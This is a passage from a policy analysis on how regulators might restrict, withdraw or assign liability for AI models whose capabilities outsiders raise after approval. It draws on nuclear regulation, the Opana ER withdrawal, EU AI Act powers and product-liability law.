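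Retiring an open-weight model would not remove existing copies, and its developer may have gone out of business by the time they become dangerous, so the regulator would collect the money before approval. Similarly, US reactor owners must show that funds will be available to dismantle the plant after it stops earning money. A $1.9 million deposit could still deter a university or a small firm from releasing a useful model. The regulator could instead charge the companies that sell access to open-weight models, since they may go on earning from a model long after its developer has stopped. If nobody sells access but people still run private copies, the public would have to pay for the test or go without it.

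## Changing or withdrawing an approval after the hazard has grown

If a retest shows that outsiders have brought an approved model close to its limit, the regulator has to decide whether the developer may keep selling it on the same terms, even though the developer may have followed every condition of its approval. Nuclear regulators have faced this problem too. A reactor's operator controls its power but not the earthquakes, floods or attackers that could damage the plant, and estimates of those hazards have risen long after the NRC licensed the plants.

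### Earthquakes and floods after Fukushima

The NRC's staff noticed the earthquake problem while reviewing applications for new sites. According to the NRC's *Issue 199*, newer models estimated a higher chance of strong shaking in the central and eastern United States than engineers had assumed. Each plant has a safe-shutdown earthquake, the shaking that its essential safety equipment must survive. Across 29 sites, the reference estimate of the yearly chance of stronger shaking than that had risen from 1 in 100,000 to about 6 or 7 in 100,000, although the plants had not changed.

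The staff opened a formal inquiry in June 2005 and finished assessing the risk in September 2010. They found no immediate danger at the 96 reactors they studied, because each had at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an earthquake damaging its core. But the estimated risk at some of the reactors had risen enough to justify looking for improvements.

In March 2011 an earthquake and the tsunami it caused, which was more than 14 metres high at the plant, disabled most of the electrical supplies at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan. A year later the NRC used section 50.54(f) of its rules, which lets it demand information to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Its letter, *Request for Information Pursuant to Title 10* (2012), told US operators to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with the methods the NRC applied to new sites, and to answer under oath.

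In the first phase, operators recalculated the hazards and, where necessary, assessed the risk. This did not alter the design basis, the set of conditions that a plant must withstand. In the second phase, the NRC decided whether plants had to change. It expected to have enough information for most plants within five years and for all of them within seven, and expected the work to take an average of 13,300 hours per plant.

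The NRC also warned of "cliff-edge" effects, in which a slightly higher flood disables much more equipment. AI models may have similar effects. An agent that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack may achieve nothing until a slightly better scaffold lets it complete the last one.

Before it had the new estimates, the NRC imposed a precaution that would help regardless of what had cut a plant's power. On the day it sent the letters, it ordered every plant to prepare to keep its fuel cool indefinitely without its installed alternating-current power, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019).

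By January 2021 every operating site had finished its re-evaluation. The NRC's *Post Fukushima Flooding and Seismic Hazard Reevaluation Status* (2021) records focused flood evaluations at 45 sites, fuller flood assessments at 6 and detailed earthquake risk studies at 15. It also records that the NRC let the owner of Indian Point and Palisades postpone its remaining work until after those plants were due to close. Fifteen plants needed modifications after an expedited earthquake review. By June 2018, thirteen years after the inquiry opened, operators had finished the upgrades that needed no shutdown.

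Critics thought the NRC had required too little. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* points out that roughly two-thirds of US plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design. The NRC had drafted a general rule that would have made operators account for the new estimates in their emergency plans, but in 2019 it removed that requirement and chose to decide plant by plant. According to the NRC (2019), its staff then had to ask the operators of 21 sites whether they regarded their planned flood measures as commitments. Some operators had not labelled them as commitments because they expected the rule to make them compulsory. An AI regulator should therefore write a developer's promised safeguards into the approval, because promises made when a rule is expected may lapse if it is not adopted.

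### Attackers after September 2001

The design-basis threat is the attack that a nuclear plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. It has been part of the NRC's regulations since 1979. Attacks are closer to the AI problem than floods are, because attackers learn, acquire better equipment and look for weaknesses.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued a series of security orders, starting on 25 February 2002 (NRC 2009). On 29 April 2003 it strengthened the design-basis threat. Operators had to add guards, patrols and barriers, and check vehicles farther from the plant. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) made similar requirements a general rule, which covers attackers willing to die, several groups entering at different points, bombs carried by boat, and cyber attacks. The first order came less than six months after the attacks, and the general rule came five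 and a half years after them.

The NRC's public rule describes attackers in general terms, while confidential guidance specifies details such as their weapons. The NRC can update the guidance after a threat review without amending the rule. An AI regulator could likewise define the general type of misuser its tests assume in public rules, and revise that misuser's budget, data and tools in confidential guidance every few months. Some commenters accused the NRC of making rules in secret. The NRC replied that only the public rule was legally binding, but that answer would probably not satisfy an AI developer whose model failed a test because of a confidential revision.

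The NRC also limited the rule to adversaries that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. The rule excludes attacks from the air because stopping an aircraft takes military weapons, but operators must still prepare to limit the damage. This suggests that governments must plan for the AI threats that developers have no means to stop, for example by helping software owners repair flaws faster.

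### The backfit rule

A backfit is a change to a plant, or to how its operator runs it, that a new or reinterpreted requirement makes necessary after licensing. Under section 50.109 of the NRC's rules (eCFR, *Backfitting*), the NRC may normally require a backfit only if a documented analysis shows that it would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs, including the cost of shutting the plant down during the work.

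The rule has three exceptions. The NRC needs no cost justification to make a plant comply with its licence, existing rules or the operator's written commitments. It also needs none for a change that is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or for one that defines or redefines what protection counts as adequate. The NRC must require any change that is necessary for adequate protection. Cost can then influence only the choice between ways of reaching the same level of safety, which the operator can ordinarily make itself.

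The courts helped set this boundary. The NRC added the cost test in 1985. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, a court then ruled that the agency could not consider economic costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The ruling came in 1987, and the NRC issued the revised rule in 1988 (NRC, 1998). The NRC used the third exception to issue the 2007 security rule without a backfit analysis, because the rule redefined adequate protection.

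The cost test can also stop a new requirement. After Fukushima, the NRC proposed requiring operators to be able to estimate radioactive releases from several reactors and fuel pools at once, which it called necessary for adequate protection. An industry commenter objected that the NRC had not shown this, and the NRC agreed. It dropped the requirement after finding that the risk was very small and that the requirement would not add substantial protection. Operators had already installed the capability voluntarily.

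The same rule could cover an approved AI model. The table uses the earlier hypothetical limit, a time horizon of 16 hours.

| Finding | Cost justification needed? | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removed a filter that its approval required | No | Order it to restore the filter |
| Outsiders have raised the horizon to 17 hours | No | Require whatever brings the risk back within the limit |
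| New evidence shows that 8 hours is already dangerous | No, but the regulator must publish its reasons | Lower the limit for every model |
| The horizon is 9 hours and an extra filter would reduce misuse | Yes | Compare the reduction in harm with the cost to the developer and its users |

Developers will spend less on a model, and customers will build less on it, if a regulator can tighten the terms of approval whenever it likes. The cost test protects both groups while the model stays below its limit. But a regulator could avoid the test by presenting every new demand as a redefinition of adequate protection. An independent review of each change to the limit would make that harder.

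An AI regulator would have to act much faster than the NRC did on earthquakes. The NRC allowed most plants five years for their re-evaluations, long enough for a model's horizon to grow 180-fold in the hypothetical case described earlier. The reactor rule lets the NRC act first and document its reasons afterwards if action cannot wait. An AI law could allow the same but make any such order lapse after, say, 60 days unless the regulator publishes its evidence. The reactor rule may change, since Power Magazine reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed revising much of its licensing system, including Part 50, which contains the rule as section 50.109.

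### Opana ER

The opioid painkiller Opana ER became more dangerous because people found another way to misuse it. The FDA approved the original tablet in 2006. In December 2011 it approved a version that was harder to crush, which the manufacturer, Endo, began selling in 2012.

The FDA soon warned, in October 2012, that some people who injected the new tablet had developed a serious blood disorder. In May 2013 it found too little evidence to let Endo label the tablet abuse-deterrent, and noted preliminary data suggesting that a growing share of misuse was by injection. In early 2015 health officials in Indiana discovered an HIV outbreak among people who injected drugs. They eventually identified 181 infections, and nearly nine in ten of the patients said they had injected extended-release oxymorphone, the type of drug sold as Opana ER.

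In March 2017 the FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the reformulated tablet's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. On 8 June the FDA asked Endo to remove it from the market and said it would otherwise begin formal withdrawal. Endo agreed in July. The request came five and a half years after the FDA approved the reformulation, and four years after it publicly noted a possible shift to injection.

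The FDA had to learn from the behaviour of people who were already misusing the drug. This was slow, and many had been harmed by the time it acted. An AI regulator can test an approved model with a new scaffold within days, so it need not wait for people to be harmed. But withdrawing one product does not remove the alternatives. Generic versions of the older, crushable tablet stayed on sale, and someone who loses access to one AI model may switch to another of similar ability.

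### Responses short of withdrawal

A regulator that can only approve a model or withdraw its approval may wait too long to act, because withdrawal hurts every customer. It could instead write a series of smaller restrictions into the conditions of approval. The times below are rough estimates of how soon a developer could put each restriction into effect.

| Response | Speed on a hosted model | Why it fails for downloaded weights |
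|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters | Hours to make an existing filter stricter, days or weeks to build and test a new one | The user can run the model without any filter. |
| Lower token or tool allowance | Minutes to hours | The user's own computer sets the limits and supplies the tools. |
| Suspended fine-tuning | Hours for new jobs, days or weeks to recheck models already tuned | Anyone with suitable hardware can continue training. |
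| Restricted users | Hours to suspend accounts, weeks to vet those who reapply | The user needs no account. |
| Withdrawal | Hours in an emergency, months if customers get time to move | Existing copies keep working. |

The right response depends on what raised the score. If customers have fine-tuned the model on dangerous data, the developer can suspend fine-tuning and disable the affected versions while other customers keep using the model. Those steps wouldn't stop a published scaffold that works with the original weights, so the developer would then have to filter requests, reduce the token allowance or restrict access to vetted users.

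Suppose the retest gives a horizon of 9 hours. By the interpolation from AISI's figures, the horizon grows with the token budget raised to the power of 0.65. To halve it, the developer must divide the budget by

2^(1/0.65) ≈ 2.9

which means cutting the allowance by about two-thirds. The horizon would fall to 4.5 hours, and with an eight-month doubling time it would take eight months to return to 9. That would give the regulator time to test a lasting solution. The calculation borrows a curve from other models, however, and a customer who spreads one task over several accounts could recover much of the lost budget.

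If the danger is severe, the regulator should make a temporary restriction wider than the evidence requires, because it can loosen the restriction later. If the model is already past its limit and the developer can't show that stronger filters work, the regulator should restrict the model to vetted users at once. Withdrawing the approval makes sense when vetted users could also cause unacceptable harm, or when the developer can't keep everyone else out.

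A regulator could still order the developer, model-sharing sites and cloud companies to stop supplying copies of an open-weight model. This would make the model harder to obtain, particularly for people with little technical skill.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission several of these options. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can do this to check whether a provider has complied with the law or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

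Besides the restriction, withdrawal or recall mentioned earlier, the Commission can request under Article 93 that a provider comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also request measures to reduce that risk. It may first discuss the problem with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. A provider that ignores a request for measures risks the fines described earlier.

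The Commission can request that a provider reduce risk because of a concern about systemic risk, even if the provider has broken no rule. In principle, this power covers danger that outsiders have added. But the Act sets no fixed deadline for moving from a first warning to a restriction. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with their duties, and outsiders have had the most time to improve these models.

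No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 appears to have become public since these powers took effect in August 2026. European regulators have, however, restricted AI services under privacy law. Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and in January 2025 its data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. That order limited DeepSeek's own chatbot, but people could still download its open weights and run them elsewhere.

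### Fairness to the developer and its customers

A developer's good conduct is a poor reason to leave a dangerous model on sale, because the public faces the same danger whoever caused it. The developer may object that it is unfair to lose a product because of something a stranger invented, but reactor operators had to strengthen their security against terrorism even though they had not caused that threat. Regulators should recognize the developer's good conduct by treating the restriction as a safety measure, separate from any fine, and by giving the developer a fair chance to respond.

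The developer should see the evidence, except details that would help people misuse the model, and be able to submit its own tests. It should also be free to choose how to get back below the limit, as reactor operators ordinarily are. If it can show that a new filter works as well as a lower token allowance, the regulator should accept the filter. When a restriction is no longer necessary, the developer should be able to have it lifted without a complete new application.

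Restricting only one developer's model could also be unfair. A scaffold that improves one model will often improve its competitors' models, so if the regulator restricts only the model named in a report, customers may move to one that is just as dangerous. The NRC sent its hazard letters to the whole industry. An AI regulator could restrict the first model immediately if necessary, then test the scaffold on similar models within weeks.

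Customers may have even less warning than the developer. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records has to test any replacement, rewrite its instructions and retrain staff. A firm with a fine-tuned model may have to repeat the tuning and may not get the same results. In its commercial wind-down of self-serve fine-tuning, OpenAI gave active customers about eight months' notice before they would have to stop starting new jobs, whereas an emergency order could take effect in hours.

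Restrictions that target the dangerous use cause less of this harm. The hospital could keep its record summaries if the developer blocked hacking tasks. A service can also continue in a reduced form, as when Anthropic passes flagged requests to an older model. If the regulator has to withdraw the whole model, it could let vetted customers keep using it for a fixed period under close monitoring. When Endo agreed to withdraw Opana ER, it likewise promised an orderly removal that would give patients time to consult their doctors.

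Customers who cannot safely lose a model even for a day could register with the developer in advance and keep a tested substitute. The substitute should come from another company and use different weights, since a newly discovered method might force the regulator to restrict several versions of the same model at once.

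## Deciding who pays for harm from added capability

Restricting a model does not help people who have already been harmed by its misuse. If an outsider's scaffold turned an approved model into an effective hacking tool, the victims might seek compensation from the outsider, the original developer or both. The rule for who pays also affects how careful each of them is beforehand. The operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident there, even if others contributed to it. That rule is hard to apply to AI because the company that trained a model may not be the one running it.

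### How nuclear law directs liability to the operator

Lawyers call such a rule channeling. In most of Western Europe it comes from the Paris Convention of 1960 and its later protocols. The operator must pay for the damage even if it did nothing wrong, and victims cannot sue anyone else. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), this rule protects every firm that supplied equipment or services to a plant, including for modifications. If a contractor's faulty modification caused an accident, the operator would still have to compensate the victims. The Vienna Convention of 1963 follows the same principle.

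This is legal channeling, because the law itself bars claims against anyone else. The United States uses economic channeling, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context* explains. A supplier may in principle be liable, but the operator's insurance pays. The standard policy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) insures the operator and "any other person or organization" legally responsible for the damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up the system, defines the people it protects in similar terms. A federal appeals court has read that definition broadly, according to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Broadly Interprets Indemnity Provisions in the Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

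The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money builds up in layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | About $15.0 billion, or $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5 per cent more, about $0.75 billion |
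| Anything further | Congress decides | No set amount |

The first three layers total about $16.3 billion, the limit of the industry's liability for one accident. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the whole pool could take nearly seven years. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. The coverage includes accidents caused by theft or sabotage.

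No US nuclear accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island, the most expensive, cost insurers about $71 million. But the damage from Fukushima exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, which calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident at three US reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics regard the limit as a subsidy because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

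Under the Paris Convention, a nuclear operator's liability must normally be at least €700 million (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy*). A supplementary convention adds public funds, up to a ceiling of €1.5 billion (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*).

The OECD agency gives two main reasons for channeling. Insurers can put all their available cover into the operator's policy instead of insuring every supplier against the same accident, and victims avoid a long dispute over which company was at fault. A 1959 report from Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum added that suppliers lose control of their goods once they deliver them. It also argued that protected suppliers would not become careless, as critics feared, because operators would buy only from suppliers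 with the best reputations for safety.

An operator that has paid under the Paris Convention can recover the money from an individual who meant to cause the damage, or from a firm that accepted the risk by contract. India's 2010 law also let operators recover from suppliers of defective equipment. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls this a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market. India's new law removes the right to recover from suppliers.

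### Who counts as the operator of an AI model

A nuclear operator holds the licence, runs the reactor and decides who may modify it. With AI, different companies may do these things.

| Role in nuclear power | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Designer and supplier | Original developer | Original developer |
| Licence holder | Original developer | Original developer |
| Operator in daily control | Developer for the weights and filters, customer for its own scaffold | Whoever downloads and runs the model |

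If an AI law channeled all liability to the original developer, it would nearly reverse nuclear law for open-weight models, because the designer would pay and the people running the model would be protected. The nuclear comparison fits hosted models better because the developer partly controls them, but the developer still cannot inspect a customer's scaffold the way a nuclear operator can inspect a contractor's pump.

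Under nuclear law, when one operator ships fuel to another, liability passes when the recipient takes charge of the fuel or at a moment fixed in a written contract. If fuel is stolen, lost or abandoned, liability stays with the operator the fuel last came from, unless another operator has assumed it. An AI law could borrow both rules. A developer could then transfer liability by contract when it gave its weights to a vetted hospital, but would remain liable for weights stolen from its servers.

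Comparing the publication of weights to abandoning fuel cannot settle who should pay for harm. In both cases no identified recipient accepts responsibility, but publication can be lawful and useful, and the developer keeps its own copy.

Legislators would also struggle to set a limit on liability. India's nuclear energy bill tied an operator's maximum liability to the reactor's thermal power. Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* lists limits from about $11 million for the smallest reactors to $340 million for those above 3,600 megawatts. An AI law could tie the limit to training compute, but the limit would stay fixed while outsiders made the model more dangerous.

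### Modified products in ordinary law

Without a special statute, courts would mostly apply existing law on negligence and defective products, which in the United States is largely state law. The traditional rule, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, makes a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change.

New York's highest court applied a similar idea in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A worker injured his hand when it went through a hole that the factory had cut in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for what the factory had done to a safe machine, despite evidence that the manufacturer knew of such changes. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the court added that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about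 the danger of removing a safety device.

Courts in many other states ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the change. An AI developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen someone fine-tuning away a model's refusals, since researchers have repeatedly shown how to do it. It would have a better defence if the harm came from a scaffold that nobody had thought of when it released the model.

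US courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot go ahead, including one against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the claims went to trial.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer.

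Where product-safety rules define a substantial modification, the directive uses their definition. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

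A scaffold that made a model much better at hacking could meet both conditions without using any training compute. The directive could therefore make a modifier liable for damage even if the modifier used far less compute than the one-third threshold for duties under the AI Act. But modifications that the developer foresaw in its risk assessment don't count as substantial under this test, so thorough testing before release could leave more of the liability with the developer.

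The phrase "outside the original manufacturer's control" matters for hosted models because, under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control over modifications it authorises or consents to. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service might therefore remain liable for the tuned models. A modifier can escape liability if the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. An engineer can often tell which parts of a machine a modification affected, but fine-tuning may change billions of weights slightly, so a court would have to rely on tests of the model before and after tuning.

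The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but a company cannot use it to claim for its own losses from a cyber attack. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. This defence could be important when a danger depends on methods invented later.

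### The case for making the developer pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safe. Under strict liability, the developer must pay even if it followed every accepted practice. The developer therefore has a reason to look for better precautions, and to delay a release if it finds none. It would also have to consider what capability outsiders might add later.

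Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after accidents that could easily have become disasters too large for any company to pay for. The developer would then pay for part of the risk of such a disaster while it still had the money.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a system modeled on nuclear liability. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of failure, the kind of threat, or the people and infrastructure affected. Developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance.

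A company's assets already limit what it can pay for harm, so a cap on liability may protect careless developers less than it seems to. Trout would set the cap well above those assets and require insurance to cover the difference. Raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably lead developers to build less rather than take more care. Holding only one company liable for an event would spare insurers from covering several companies for it, as exclusive liability does in nuclear power.

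Trout expects insurers to improve safety as well as pay claims. They would have too few past disasters to set premiums from statistics, so they would need to study how accidents could happen and inspect the companies they insure. US nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to plants and share their recommendations. The nuclear industry also polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility's chief executive ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and helped force him out.

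For capability added later, insurance has an advantage over a single approval because an insurer can raise the premium each year as better scaffolds appear. But the insurer needs tests of the model to do this. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". Such a dispute would arise if a hacker used three modified models and some ordinary software.

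Trout relies on earlier research which found that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that operators can do less to prevent it when AI is more autonomous or when developers know more than operators do. But the modifier may know more than the developer about a private fine-tune or scaffold. In that case, holding only the developer liable would protect the modifier, who is best able to prevent the harm.

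### The case for making the modifier pay

A company or person that modifies a model chooses the change, knows its purpose and often profits from it. If the modifier pays for the harm, it has a reason to test the result and to abandon modifications whose dangers outweigh their value. Making the original developer pay for harm from other people's changes would encourage it to ban modification, as some router makers did. In aviation, too, the holder of a supplemental certificate is responsible for its own change.

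Developers of open-weight models also object that they cannot control downloaded copies or charge for the added risk. A university that published a free model could face claims years later over a stranger's modification. If insurers would not cover such claims, only the richest companies could publish weights, and even they might not. Researchers would lose models they can inspect, and hospitals would lose models they can run without sending patients' records to another firm.

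A supporter of developer liability could answer that publication is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that a developer can fine-tune its own model before deciding whether to publish it. A compromise would make an open-weight developer liable for harm from modifications that a test to the required standard would have revealed, but not for harm from methods developed after publication. Victims of those later methods might then have nobody to sue.

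Legislators could instead make both parties liable. Under joint and several liability, a victim may claim the whole loss from either party, and the one who pays can recover a share from the other. The EU directive uses this rule when several companies are liable for the same damage. The rule protects victims when one company is bankrupt, but also encourages them to sue the richer one, which will usually be the original developer.

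Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could clarify how existing liability law applies to those who modify AI models, instead of regulating them directly. This would keep regulation narrow, but they think it might not reduce the risks enough.

### A model of safety rules for both parties

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study whom a regulator should target. Its model covers minimum safety standards rather than liability, but it shows how a rule for one company can change another's behaviour.

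A general-purpose developer and a specialist first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to a safety level β₀, and the specialist may raise it to β₁. Each pays a cost that grows with the square of its own contribution. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to final safety, and the profits are

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

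where δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Either company may walk away, in which case both get nothing.

The following figures come from applying these formulas with an equal revenue split and r, c₀ and c₁ all set to 1. Laufer and colleagues use the same cost values and safety standards in their examples.

| Minimum standard | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
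|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for developer, 1 for specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard of 0.49 for the specialist alone makes the product slightly less safe. The developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist loses almost all its profit but still prefers a small profit to none. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak standard for the specialist alone reduces safety whenever both companies get part of the revenue. Standards for both companies can raise safety and profits together, because neither company can leave the work to the other.

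They also simulated 49,686 games in which companies invested in performance as well as safety. Weak standards aimed mainly at the specialist again backfired. Some standards that applied to both companies left each better off than it would have been without regulation.

The model fits ordinary business customers better than the modifiers regulators worry about most. It assumes that safer products earn more, that the two companies have a contract, and that the specialist can add safety but not remove it. None of these assumptions holds for someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded AI model. The result is still a good reason not to put every duty on legitimate modifiers and none on the developer.

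### Who takes the cheaper precaution

Liability rules might affect the precautions that developers and modifiers take. Suppose a modified model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million. The developer can halve that chance by spending $1 million on a filter for this version, and the modifier can halve it by spending $3 million to redesign its product. If both act, the second precaution halves the remaining risk.

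The total expected cost is lowest when only the developer acts, at $1 million for the filter plus $5 million in remaining losses. If the modifier also acts, the total rises from $6 million to $6.5 million, because the modifier spends $3 million to avoid $2.5 million in losses. If only the modifier acts, the total is $8 million.

Now suppose the developer cannot see the modification. To be sure of covering it, the developer would have to spend $30 million on filters for all 30 of its fine-tuning customers, even though the other 29 versions are harmless. The table assumes that both companies can pay any damages and do not bargain with each other.

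| Who pays for the harm | Developer can see the modification | Developer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer acts, $6 million | Nobody acts, $10 million |
| Modifier | Modifier acts, $8 million | Modifier acts, $8 million |
| Half each | Developer acts, $6 million | Nobody acts, $10 million |

Developer liability works best when the developer can see the modification; otherwise, modifier liability works better. Equal sharing fails when the modification is hidden because the modifier would spend $3 million on a precaution that reduces total damages by $5 million but its own share by only $2.5 million. The modifier would need to bear more than 60 per cent of the loss for the precaution to be worth its cost.

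If the developer can see the change, its share of the cost of harm can be less than half. If its share is above 40 per cent, it will add the filter whatever it expects the modifier to do. If its share is between 20 and 40 per cent, each company may rely on the other to act, and they may end up taking the more expensive precaution.

Bargaining can correct a rule that places liability on the wrong party. If the modifier is liable, it can pay the developer $2 million to add the filter. The developer makes a $1 million profit, and the modifier's expected cost, including the payment, falls from $8 million to $7 million. Such a deal is realistic when the modifier is a business customer with a contract, but not when it is a stranger who has downloaded the weights.

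A law could combine the better results by making the developer pay for harm from modifications reported to it, and the modifier pay for harm from those it hid. A modifier that could afford damages would then gain by reporting, and the developer could add the cheap filter. Victims could claim from the developer in either case, and the developer could recover the money from a modifier that had hidden its work.

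### Modifiers who cannot pay or whom nobody can find

The example assumed that both companies could pay $1 billion. A start-up with $20 million can lose no more than that, so a 1 per cent chance of disaster costs it only $200,000 on average. It has no financial reason to spend $3 million on a precaution. The precaution reduces the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, so it pays for itself only if the modifier has at least $600 million to lose:

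0.005 × $600 million = $3 million

The figure for the developer's $1 million filter is $200 million. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too little money for liability to affect it properly.

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. If an insurer charged the expected loss, the start-up's premium would be $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, so spending $3 million on the precaution would save a net $2 million. The insurer would need to check that the precaution worked, and many start-ups could not afford even the lower premium. Pricing them out would be reasonable if the modification carried $5 million of expected harm, but a mistake if the insurer had overestimated the danger. A legislator could limit the requirement to modifications that need their own approval, which would exempt thousands of harmless ones.

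Requiring insurance does not help when the person who modified the model is anonymous, since nobody can make an unknown person buy it. A compensation fund could pay the victims in these cases. If 20 developers of approved models each promised up to $500 million after a disaster, the fund would have up to $10 billion. Nuclear operators already share accident costs in this way, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. A developer that never published its weights would object to paying for misuse of weights that others had published, so contributions could depend on how easily outsiders can modify each model.

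Even a large fund may be too small to cover every claim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that only governments can reliably ensure full compensation once claims exceed what private insurers can pay. Taxpayers would then pay for part of the harm caused by a product that others sold, as they might after a severe nuclear accident.

### Proving what caused the harm

A victim usually has to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's product or conduct. With a modified model, this means showing that the attacker used the model, that it provided help the attacker would otherwise have lacked, and sometimes that it would not have provided that help without the modification.

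Suppose that a type of attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time without a model's help and 15 per cent of the time with it. Among successful attacks that used the model, the share that would have failed without it is

(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3

If 300 such attacks succeeded, about 100 of them would have failed without the model. But each victim could show only a one-in-three chance that the model had made the difference, so all 300 would lose under a "more likely than not" standard. Victims could win on statistics alone only if the model more than doubled the success rate. A court could instead award each victim a third of the loss, though US courts have allowed such awards only in certain kinds of case.

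Tests can help a court divide responsibility between the developer and the modifier. An expert could run the original and modified models on the attack with the same tools and token budget. If the original succeeded almost as often, the modifier would have a good defence. The expert would need the exact version the attacker used, which might exist only on the attacker's computer. For a hosted model, logs could provide much of the evidence, so a licence could require the developer to preserve them after an incident.

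The EU directive makes these cases somewhat easier for victims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely.

Channeling settles who pays but does not remove the problem of proving causation. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) includes proof that radiation caused a claimant's harm among the legal issues in US nuclear cases. Someone who develops cancer years after a release may know whom to sue but be unable to prove that the release caused it.

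### Contracts that shift the loss

Companies can also shift the cost to one another through an indemnity, a promise to repay another company's losses. A developer might require every customer that fine-tunes its model to cover any resulting claims. Williams and colleagues note that developers already disclaim liability for modifications by others.

An indemnity can undo the incentives a liability rule was meant to create. In the example where the developer could see the modification, the developer bought the $1 million filter because it was liable. If the customer had promised to reimburse the developer for all damages, the developer would have no reason to buy the filter, and the customer would take the $3 million precaution unless it could negotiate a better contract. A small firm that depended on one developer's model might have little power to negotiate.

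A promise to repay is also limited by what the company making it can pay. If a start-up with $20 million promised to cover a $1 billion claim, the developer would still have to pay the other $980 million. The contract does not bind victims either, because under the EU directive a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

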